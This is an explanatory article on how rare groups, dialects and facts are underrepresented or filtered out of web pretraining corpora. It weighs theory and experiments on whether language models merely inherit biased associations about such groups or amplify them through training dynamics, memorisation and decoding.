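# Rare groups and rare facts in pretraining data, and whether large models amplify biased associations about them

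## Rare groups, rare facts and the meaning of amplification

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from the web. A few groups of people, languages and facts appear in this corpus millions of times, but most appear rarely. Models tend to learn the rare ones poorly, and the few texts about a small group may focus on a stereotype. Whether a model repeats the skew in its corpus or increases it is a separate question. That question is harder to answer than it seems, partly because people often mean different things when they say that models "amplify" bias.

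In pretraining, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so the penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The training text has no labels showing which statements are true. A fact affects the model only through the sentences that express it, so a fact with ten such sentences can affect the parameters ten times in each pass over the corpus. Models that work with pictures learn from captioned images, and the number of captions matters in much the same way.

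These counts are very uneven. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the distribution of information in web text as roughly a power law. In the simplest version, Zipf's law, the item at rank r appears 1/r times as often as the most common item. The table shows the resulting counts for an imaginary corpus that mentions a million different items, the most common of them ten million times.

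| Rank of item | Mentions of that item | Share of all mentions that go to items up to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100% |

The thousand most common items, or one in every thousand, account for more than half of all mentions. The 900,000 least common items share 16%, an average of about 26 mentions each. Researchers call this part of the distribution the long tail.

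### How a corpus comes to be skewed

Part of the skew exists before anyone builds a corpus, because some people put far more text on the web than others. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published one of the first close audits of a web corpus, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They studied C4, a set of 365 million English documents from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have some of the world's largest English-speaking populations, but their servers hosted only 3.4%, 0.06%, 0.03% and 0.1% as many pages as American ones. A server's location is a poor guide to where the writer is, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server in Virginia, so the gap between writers is presumably smaller than the gap between servers.

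In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at who writes web text. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page, and extracted the creator's interests, occupation and country from that page. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Most sites with an identifiable country came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and the most common occupations among individuals were in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media.

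Newer corpora reach much further beyond English. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages, though *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of its Slovak part, notes that all such corpora depend on language-identification software, which makes well-documented mistakes. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and FineWeb2 by region wherever the web address allowed it. They found some text for every combination of world region and cultural topic they checked, but the amounts differed more than a hundredfold between regions. The gap between individual pairs of language and country is far wider, with 1.33 billion documents for British English and 546 for Chichewa in Malawi. The labels are weak, since they cover only a quarter of the documents, and British English is probably the largest pair because so many American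 pages have .com addresses, which name no country.

Thin coverage also tends to come from few sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues had enough text to analyse 5,954 language-and-country pairs, and in 34% of these, more than half of the documents came from one website. For 83 pairs, a single site supplied every document, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a content farm publishing machine translations. A model can then learn little about the place in that language beyond what that site carries.

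Some English dialects are also rare in pretraining data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use. It made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in ordinary corpora and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. They call this underrepresentation, meaning that the share in the corpus is below the share in a stated reference, here the US population. Even these figures may be too high. They come from a classifier fitted to tweets, and native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of a sample of the C4 texts it had selected. Many of the others were lists of search terms and the names of rappers.

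Developers then filter what they have collected, and the filters remove more text from some groups than from others. C4's developers dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep a search engine's autocompletions clean. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this step and found that the list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation than pages that mention race or ethnicity. The list caught much of what it was meant to catch, but it also removed a lot of other text. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into largely sexual clusters, and the rest included medicine, law and politics. When the team read removed documents that mention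 "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or not sexual.

Many later corpora rely more on "quality" filters, which score a page by its similarity to reference text such as Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters over their websites, some to assess quality and others to identify English. One quality filter, built to recognise a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, put a third of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth but scored news correspondents and game developers highly. Its scores therefore depended largely on subject matter. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on several filters. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages connected with Eastern Asia as pages connected with Northern Europe, and pages from Asia did worse even after the researchers controlled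 for topic and length. Some of those pages contain passages in two languages, which lowers their scores on a filter designed to detect only one. The filters did not always favour the more powerful, however. They generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', and a country's scores had no significant relation to its gross domestic product.

Later audits have found more mixed results. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, traced mentions of named people through seven filters. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter modelled on pages popular with Reddit users removed far more of both, but a smaller share of the women's mentions (33.1%) than of the men's (44.6%). Results for African American Language are more consistent. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automated filters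 were more likely to remove it than mainstream White English. Quality filters may matter more here than filters that target offensive language. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, also tested a model trained on the Dolma corpus. How well the model predicted a slang term correlated with the term's quality score but not with its toxicity score, though this does not show that quality filtering was the cause.

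*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All of these sentences came from a pool that at least one of four filters had already flagged. The percentages therefore show how often the word list flagged sentences within that pool, and can't be used to estimate how much of all text about transgender people is removed. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but the team had chosen the sample to include many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. Outsiders can't easily check how these findings apply to today's commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that developers now mostly keep their filtering code and its results private.

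### Reporting bias

Even a corpus of everything ever written would misrepresent the world, because people write about what seems worth mentioning. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, about four times as often as "breathed" (725,034), although people breathe far more often than they murder. Researchers call this tendency reporting bias, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) also examines it in captioned images.

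Groups that writers seldom mention are likely to suffer more from this than groups they mention often. There are millions of ordinary documents about Americans alongside the sensational ones. English-language writers have little reason to mention the daily life of a small people on another continent, and may write about them only when something unusual happens.

### Two senses of "rare"

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents mentions a small ethnic group in 500 of them, and 300 of those report on one smuggling trial. The link between the group and smuggling is rare by count, since it occurs in three of every million documents. But its conditional share, the fraction of the group's mentions that carry the trait, is 60%, so a model predicting text about the group will mostly be predicting text about smuggling. If the same 300 documents were about a nationality with five million mentions,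 they would make up 0.006% of its mentions and hardly matter.

African American Language in C4 comes fairly close to this pattern. The documents that the classifier picked out make up 0.07% of the corpus. Annotators judged that 24.5% of the texts they accepted as human-written and as containing the dialect reinforced stereotypes of the dialect or its speakers. At those rates, fewer than two documents in ten thousand contain the dialect and reinforce such stereotypes, yet they make up about a quarter of the corpus's examples of the dialect. That share is uncertain because the three annotators agreed about stereotyping no better than chance. They agreed much better on whether a text seemed to be written by a native speaker, and Deas and colleagues found that 51% of the texts with dialect features did not. Some of these were posts by corporate social media accounts.

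A biased association is a link between a group and a trait that is stronger than a stated reference warrants. Conditional share measures the strength of that link, while raw counts measure how much material the model had to learn from.

### Four things that can go wrong

The simplest failure is omission. A model may never mention a group that appears five hundred times in its training data. Badhe and colleagues describe models that recall people and events well known in the Global North but omit comparable ones from elsewhere or invent details about them. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure in image generators, which may be unable to draw a rare object on request.

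A model may also serve the group less accurately. Badhe and colleagues cite tests in which models reliably solved reasoning problems in standard English but failed on the same kind of problem phrased in African American Vernacular English. Models can also be less accurate about rare facts. In one of the medical studies they review, openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt listed the relevant signs.

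Majority substitution occurs when a model applies the pattern of a common group or fact to a rare one that it has learned poorly. For example, a model asked about a particular man born in eighteenth-century France might answer that he was a peasant, because most people there were. The answer is fluent and statistically sensible, but wrong. Models make the same kind of error when they apply Western norms to other societies.

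Bias amplification means that an association is stronger in a model's output than in comparable training data. In the imaginary corpus, smuggling has a conditional share of 60%. If a model mentions smuggling in 80% of its descriptions of this people, it has amplified the association. If it does so in 60%, it has reproduced the skew unchanged, which is bias inheritance. If the figure is 2%, the same as for people in general, this could be majority substitution, where the model has learned so little about this people that it describes them like anybody else.

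Substitution and amplification thus push this particular output in opposite directions, even though thin data can lie behind both. A test that records only whether the model got the group wrong cannot separate them. Nor do the four outcomes exclude one another. A model may leave a group out of nearly every answer and stereotype it in the few where it does appear, and an evaluator who counts only appearances will miss the second problem. (How to put a number on amplification is a further difficulty, since several formulas exist and they can disagree.)

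The 60% can also change after pretraining. Post-training on instructions, preferences or rewards turns the base model that pretraining produces into a usable assistant, and may weaken an association or merely hide it. Decoding, the rule for choosing output from the model's probabilities, can change the figure too. If the rule always picks the most likely continuation, a model that gives smuggling a probability of 60% at the decisive word would mention it every time.

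### Three references

Whether a figure such as 80% is too high depends on the baseline. Suppose 40% of the workers in an occupation are women, and women appear in 30% of the captioned training images of that occupation and in 35% of the pictures an image model generates when asked for people in it.

| Reference | Share of women | Verdict on a model that draws women in 35% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
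| Training data | 30% | It has reduced the skew |
| The world | 40% | It shows too few women, by 5 points |
| Equal split | 50% | It shows too few women, by 15 points |

All three verdicts are correct, but only the comparison with the training data shows whether the model amplified a bias. When the model is compared with the workforce, its shortfall includes any error already in the corpus, so a model that had improved on its data could still appear to exaggerate the bias. People can reasonably choose an equal split as the ideal, but comparing a model with that ideal doesn't show where a skew came from. It can also hide majority substitution, because a model that described every people exactly as it describes Americans would treat them all equally.

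Dodge and colleagues made an early comparison between a model's bias and its training data. They studied UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which had been pretrained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnicities, such as which of two women was the bad driver, without giving any evidence either way. "Jewish" and "Arab" were two of the most polarised of the 15 ethnicities, with the model leaning towards positive answers for "Jewish" and negative ones for "Arab". The team then counted emotionally charged words in C4 paragraphs that mention either group. Such words were positive 73.2% of the time in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and 65.7% of the time in those mentioning "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles.

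The data and the model are biased in the same direction, as we would expect if the model inherited its bias from the data. But the authors caution that they have not shown a causal link, and UnifiedQA had further training after C4. The two measurements also use different units. We cannot work out from a gap of 7.5 points in the share of positive words how large the gap in the model's answers should be, so the comparison cannot separate inheritance from amplification.

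### The claim of catastrophic inheritance

Chen and colleagues give the general worry its most dramatic name. In their position paper, "catastrophic inheritance" is the harm that large models do in later uses because of weaknesses they took over from biased pretraining data. They write it as

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

Here f is the model someone gets by training an architecture M on pretraining data D_up with method A_up. Someone else then adapts that model to a new task, using data D_down and method A_down, and g is the resulting harm. The formula lists what the harm may depend on, but does not by itself give a way to calculate it.

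Skewed distributions are one of three kinds of defect that Chen and colleagues describe, along with low-quality and unethical content. Their main example is CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. Its makers tried to balance the data by taking at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 visual concepts, but many concepts still fell short of that number. Chatbots and image generators built on CLIP then fail to recognise or draw rare concepts. In another example, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked an AI tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. Chen and colleagues doubt that larger datasets will fix these problems, because scaling up also brings in more unbalanced and biased material. They add that fine-tuning, which is training on a narrower task, may hide the damage without removing it.

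The examples mostly support the claim that models inherit the skews of their data, rather than the further claim that models make those skews worse. A generator that cannot draw a rare object is a case of omission or lower accuracy, and the altered headshot looks like majority substitution. Testing whether large models worsen skews requires comparing the strength of an association in the training data with its strength in the output, and neither example includes that comparison. For the headshot, this would mean measuring how often "professional" goes with light skin and blue eyes in the tool's own training images, and how often it does so across many of the tool's pictures.

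## Theory: why training favours the majority

A language model that predicted its training text as well as possible would reproduce the proportions in that text. Take again the imaginary people who appear in 500 documents, 300 of them about a smuggling trial, and suppose that a single word decides whether a sentence about them turns to smuggling or to something else. If the model gives smuggling a probability of q, its average penalty at that word is

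−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This average is lowest, at 0.67, when q = 0.6. It rises to 0.78 if the model exaggerates the link by setting q to 0.8, and to 2.36 if the model uses 0.02, the figure for people in general. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for exaggerating the link as well as for ignoring it. If models amplify biased associations, either they don't reach this minimum in training or something changes their output afterwards.

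Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that an ideal base model would match its training distribution exactly, but that reaching this ideal would take a prohibitive amount of data. Real base models come close in some respects. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that they are well calibrated when they answer questions without reasoning first. This means roughly that if 60% of a model's sampled answers to a question agree, that answer has about a 60% chance of being right. The result held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, but a version of Mistral 7B further trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models' output becomes too random as a text gets longer, which would tend to flatten associations rather than sharpen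 them.

However, these are averages over many questions or whole texts. The 500 documents about the small group make up 0.0005% of the corpus, so a model could be badly wrong about the group and still look well calibrated overall.

### The majority comes first

Training moves towards the minimum in small steps, and the steps mostly follow the majority. To analyse this, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the training loss, which is the average penalty over all examples, into two parts:

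L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L₁ for the majority's contribution to the loss L, and L₀ for the minority's. If both groups are equally hard to predict, a minority with 3% of the examples contributes 3% of the loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers L fastest. When L₀ is small, this is almost the direction that would lower L₁ alone.

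Bachoc and colleagues call a point where training on the majority alone could come to rest a stereotypical predictor. A point where training on all the data could come to rest is a representative predictor. They prove that, under strong imbalance, the two kinds of point come in pairs, and that the distance within each pair is small:

‖θ̂₁ − θ̂‖ ≤ 4τ/δ

In this formula, θ̂₁ is the stereotypical predictor and θ̂ is the representative one. The number τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, so it shrinks as the minority gets smaller. The number δ is a lower limit on how sharply the majority's loss curves around the points where its slope is zero. A smaller minority or a more sharply curved majority loss therefore brings the two predictors closer together. The theorem assumes that the majority's loss curves in every direction at those points. Bachoc and colleagues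 defend this assumption partly by noting that many training methods add a small penalty on large parameters, which tends to make it hold.

A model that recognises the minority can have parameters very close to those of a model that ignores it. To test this, researchers took the cars and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and kept all the trucks but only about 3% of the cars. They first trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the trucks alone, which produced a stereotypical model with no reason to answer anything but "truck". They then continued training on all the remaining images, cars included. Over 30 runs, removing the bias took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the training data, but the final parameters differed from the stereotypical ones by only 0.6% of their overall size.

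The 469 epochs reflect a deliberately bad starting point. When the team started the same classifier from random parameters, it reached 99% accuracy overall after about 100 epochs and on the minority after about 140. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would still have stopped about 40 epochs too early, but this gap is much smaller than the one from the bad starting point.

The model learns the minority last because, almost everywhere, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. The exceptions all lie within a distance of 2τ/δ of the stationary points of the majority's loss. Training gives up some accuracy on the majority to improve on the minority only in these regions, and progress there is slow because the gradients are tiny. When ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with one of the ten categories cut to 1% of its images, its accuracy on that category stayed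 close to zero for about 60 epochs. Reaching 90% accuracy on the rare category took almost four times as much training in total as reaching 90% overall. Larger networks still had a delay, but a relatively shorter one.

Bachoc and colleagues therefore recommend longer training and larger models. But they mostly measured accuracy on the training examples, which one of their own tests suggests can be misleading. They applied XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, to US census data in which the minority was women with high incomes. As they extended training by adding trees, accuracy on this minority rose from 55% to 85% in the training data, but only from 53% to 60% on new cases.

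The size of the majority's head start also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the parameters. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a simple model of the problem. If an item has frequency π and the step size is α, the fraction of the original error left after t steps of gradient descent is

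(1 − απ)^t

Suppose the most common item makes up 10% of the data and a rare one 0.01%. In plain gradient descent, a step size of 10 removes the common item's error in a single step, and a much larger one would make training unstable. After 100 steps, the rare item still has 90% of its error. The optimiser Adam largely avoids this imbalance by rescaling the change to each parameter, which roughly cancels the effect of frequency. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

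Adam does not entirely remove the majority's advantage. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on facts about more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often, and most appeared rarely. Every optimiser they tried learned the facts about frequent people almost perfectly. Adam beat gradient descent on the rare people, but a newer optimiser, Muon, did substantially better than Adam. Muon breaks each update to a table of weights into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so the directions that encode common facts cannot dominate.

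Some of the majority's head start therefore comes from the training recipe, not only from the data. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon as a state-of-the-art optimiser for pretraining, but *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) notes that most open models were pretrained with Adam. When Bachoc and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 image classification experiment with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the relative delay for ResNet-18 was even longer.

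The title of their paper describes this as bias amplification, but the "stereotype" in a stereotypical predictor is the majority's pattern applied to everybody, not a stereotype about the minority. A language model stuck at such a point would therefore show majority substitution. Slow learning of rare groups explains why models get them wrong, but on its own it would weaken most associations specific to those groups.

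### One model for several groups

A model has to serve every group with the same parameters, which can help or harm the smaller ones. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, work out the consequences for ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to the data and adds a penalty on large weights. They measure bias as the difference in test error between two groups. The expected disparity is the difference when each group has a model of its own, and the observed disparity is the difference when one model learns from both. Their measure of amplification is the ratio of the two:

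amplification = observed disparity / expected disparity

A ratio above 1 counts as amplification, which here means a wider gap in error between the groups, not a stronger association. Suppose separate models have errors of 10 and 14, and a shared model has errors of 6 and 12. The shared model has lower error for both groups, but the gap has grown from 4 to 6, so the ratio is 1.5.

In this theory, sharing can amplify a disparity even if the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. Differences in how much the groups' features vary, how noisy their labels are or how their features relate to the outcome can each be enough. The ratio also depends on model size. When there are more features than training examples, models with more parameters than examples tend to have ratios above 1, and the ratio can be very large if the number of features is close to the number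 of examples. In experiments with somewhat fewer features than examples, models with fewer parameters than examples generally had ratios below 1.

Training one model on several groups can help a group whose own data are poor. The team tested this with pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. They gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones a wrong label, then trained neural networks to tell low digits from high ones. Networks trained separately on each colour differed considerably in accuracy, but a single network trained on both colours was about equally accurate on each, because what it learned from the cleaner red digits also applied to the green ones. A language model could benefit in the same way where a small group resembles larger ones. Where the small group differs, the same sharing leads to majority substitution.

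Subramonian and colleagues also find that, in their setting, training for longer has much the same effect as reducing the penalty on large weights. After a short training run the ratio is close to 1. With further training it generally rises and levels off for models with more parameters than examples, and falls for models with fewer. A developer might therefore limit amplification in a large model by stopping training early, which seems to contradict the advice of Bachoc and colleagues to train for longer.

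The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Bachoc and colleagues mostly ask when a model has learned to fit the minority's training examples, which takes time. Subramonian and colleagues ask whether a shared model has a larger gap in test error than separate models would. A model that has barely started training can have a ratio of 1 and still perform badly on both groups. Hall and colleagues (2022) found that amplification in image classifiers varies with model size, training time and the amount of data, so a single rule about when to stop training seems unlikely to hold everywhere.

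Extra capacity can do more obvious harm when the data contain a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people in the photographs were women, so a network could use gender as a shortcut to predict hair colour. The team gave the rarer combinations of hair colour and gender extra weight, so that all four counted equally in training. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the combination it classified worst. For large networks that fitted every training image, this rate exceeded 60%, even though their average error was lower.

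Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a small network can't memorise the exceptions, so it has to learn what blond hair looks like. A large network can use gender for most pictures and memorise the few blond men. It then classifies the training images perfectly but fails on new pictures of blond men. In simulations, this happened only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough. With groups of equal size, larger models had lower error on the worst group.

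The harm from size appeared when the team gave rare groups extra weight. Without it, the worst group did badly at every size. Ordinary pretraining doesn't give rare groups extra weight, so this result does not show that larger language models must be more biased.

A third mechanism could exaggerate a trait rather than just lower accuracy. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) compared how often a classifier predicts a class with how often the class occurs, which is closer to comparing a model's output with its data. They studied logistic regression, a simple classifier, on artificial data with two equally common classes. With few training examples, gradient descent put too much weight on "weak" features, which are only slightly informative. If more of the weak features pointed towards one class, together they made the classifier predict that class too often.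 The excess shrank as the training set grew from 100 examples to 1,000.

The same thing happened in a deep network that labelled faces as "attractive" or not. Leino and colleagues eliminated 95% of its bias by removing some of the features it relied on. Such errors could also arise with a rare group, because its mentions form a small sample. If several incidental words appear beside a trait in those few mentions, a model might give them too much weight and predict the trait too readily. This is an inference from classifiers to generated text.

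These models differ from language models in other important ways. Subramonian and colleagues represent a neural network by a linear model with random features, and they acknowledge that nonlinear networks may amplify bias by other mechanisms. The large classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues study fit every training example, which a language model cannot do when the same opening text has many different continuations. A language model also spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary rather than choosing among a few labels. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect worse performance on small groups, but it is much less useful for predicting which traits a model will attach to them.

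Experiments on language models provide some more direct evidence on capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained a small model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the model memorised almost none of them. Above 30%, it started to learn them steadily. At 20%, the model still knew almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

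Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited room lowers its average loss most by storing whatever is most useful per unit of space, and a set of seldom-used facts may not be worth storing at all. Consistent with this, randomly discarding some of the biographies helped models memorise more of them in total, because each remaining one appeared more often. Larger models could memorise the biographies when they made up a smaller share of the data, so the 25% threshold for a tiny model does not give a precise threshold for today's large ones. The sudden jump still matters, because a model may have stored almost nothing specific about a thinly covered subject and would then have only the general pattern to rely on.

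### Why rare examples can count for so much

So far the main danger for a rare group has been that the model ignores it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed why a model that aims for high accuracy has to do the opposite and memorise many examples that it sees only once. He defined how strongly a learning method A memorises the label of example i in a dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i]

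A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because that very example was in its training data.

Feldman treats a category such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species seen from different angles. If their frequencies have a long tail, many subpopulations will appear exactly once in a dataset of n examples. Some of these are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again, so memorising them is useless. Others each make up around one in n of all cases, and together they are common enough to affect accuracy. With only one example of each, the learning method can't tell the two kinds apart, so it has to memorise both to avoid missing the useful ones.

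In his numerical example, a training set has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the set. A method that failed to fit these single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. In a well-represented subpopulation, the other examples outweigh a wrong label. But when the mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, the data contain no evidence against the label, and memorising it is still the best policy as long as labels are usually right. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

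For rare groups, probably the most important part of the theory is that a false claim may have little other text to compete with. A false claim about Americans competes with millions of other sentences about them, but one about a rarely mentioned people may be the only sentence on its subject, and a model that learns well will reproduce it as fact. What the model inherits about such a people therefore depends on what a handful of writers happened to say.

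Feldman's proofs concern classification, and there is less evidence for his theory in language than in images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first to test the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites experiments on both images and text as support, but says it is unclear how closely some of the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can also be useful beyond their own narrow case, because models can handle new combinations of the rare features they have memorised.

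Anything that limits memorisation will therefore tend to hurt rare groups most. Feldman uses this to explain earlier findings that compressing a model, or training it under strict privacy guarantees, can disproportionately reduce accuracy for less frequent subgroups.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a related result for language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They studied arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot infer from other information. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should be expected to make up at least 20% of birthdays. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once, although limited capacity or slow learning could still cause this.

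A base model can thus get the overall proportions right but individual facts wrong. It may spread its guesses sensibly over the calendar and still get a particular person's birthday wrong. Where there is a general pattern, as with the occupations of eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the guesses would presumably follow it, so the model would often give a common occupation for someone who had a rare one.

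### A group with forty mentions

The data themselves can be unstable when a group is rarely mentioned. Suppose a corpus mentions a group 40 times, and 24 of the mentions share one trait, so the trait's conditional share is 60%. If we treat the mentions as a random sample of what people might have written about the group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. The table compares this with a group that has the same conditional share but 400,000 mentions.

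| | 40 mentions | 400,000 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions with the trait | 24 | 240,000 |
| Conditional share | 60% | 60% |
| 95% interval | 45% to 74% | 59.8% to 60.2% |
| Effect of changing one mention | 2.5 points | 0.00025 points |

A single writer choosing a different subject would have changed the share for the small group by 2.5 percentage points. The same change for the large group would have required ten thousand writers to choose differently.

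The interval is probably too narrow, because mentions of small groups are often not independent. In recent web corpora, many language-country pairs get most of their text from one website. If all 24 mentions were copies of one news story, removing duplicates would leave 17 documents, only one of which carried the trait, and the share would fall from 60% to 6%.

Chance also makes small groups look extreme. If a thousand groups had 40 mentions each, and every mention had an even chance of carrying the trait, about 130 groups would have the trait in 60% or more of their mentions, and about as many would have it in 40% or less. An investigator looking for the most stereotyped groups would find many among the small ones. But this skew is in the corpus before training, so a model that reproduces it inherits the bias without amplifying it.

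How closely a model follows these 40 mentions depends on which of the earlier effects is stronger. Strong memorisation would keep its estimate near 60%, while slow learning or limited capacity would pull it towards the model's general expectation of 2%. Suppose the model gives that expectation as much weight as 40 mentions. Its estimate for the small group would then be (24 + 0.8)/80, or 31%, and its estimate for the large group would be 59.99%. Real training doesn't follow this formula, but a penalty on large weights or an early stop has a broadly similar effect, pulling estimates based on few examples towards the average.

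### Turning probabilities into text

None of the mechanisms described so far reliably turns a 60% share in the data into a larger share in the model's predictions. Memorisation preserves the share, slow learning and limited capacity tend to lower it, and chance can shift the share in the data either way. Only the overuse of weak features tends to raise it, and the evidence for that comes from classifiers. However, decoding can strengthen an association even if the model has learned its data perfectly.

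The simplest rule is to always choose the most likely answer, which turns the 60% for smuggling into 100%. Classifiers that output the most likely label follow the same rule, and Leino and colleagues show that this can produce bias even in an ideal classifier. In one dataset on drug use, 78% of people belonged to the larger class, but a simple classifier assigned about 90% of people to it. The features gave too little information about individuals, so the larger class was often the best guess. Leino and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that any correction for this kind of bias would make the predictions less accurate.

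Developers can also have the model sample its words at random, and adjust how random the choice is with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the probability p of each option becomes proportional to

p^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes the same as always choosing the likeliest option. At a temperature of 0.7, if two options have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to about 64%. If they have probabilities of 5% and 95%, the 5% falls to about 1.5%.

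The outcome also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, as the next table shows.

| Share of the association | What else the model might say | At temperature 0.7 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | One alternative at 40% | 64% | 100% |
| 60% | Forty alternatives at 1% each | 90% | 100% |
| 30% | One alternative at 40%, thirty at 1% each | 36% | 0% |
| 5% | One alternative at 95% | 1.5% | 0% |
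| 5% | Ninety-five alternatives at 1% each | 9% | 100% |

An association with a share of only 5% can dominate the output completely if every other option is even less likely. This could easily happen to a group whose few mentions have little in common apart from one repeated story. The middle row is a partial exception, because moderate sharpening can also raise the second most common association when the remaining share is split among many options, though always choosing the most likely option would still eliminate that second association.

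The calculation assumes that a single word expresses each association, but real text can use several. Suppose a model splits its 60% for smuggling equally between "smugglers", "traffickers" and "runners", 20% each, and gives "farmers" 25%. If it always picks the most likely word, it will call these people farmers every time, even though smuggling was the more likely topic. Finding the actual effect therefore requires measurement, such as comparing the open model OLMo with its own training data.

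With those qualifications, sharpening strengthens a rare association only if it is already the model's most likely output about the group. The smuggling trial can meet that condition for the group with 500 mentions. It would have almost no chance of meeting it for a nationality with five million mentions, and sharpening would push the association's probability even closer to zero.

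## Frequency studies: how often a fact must appear to be learned

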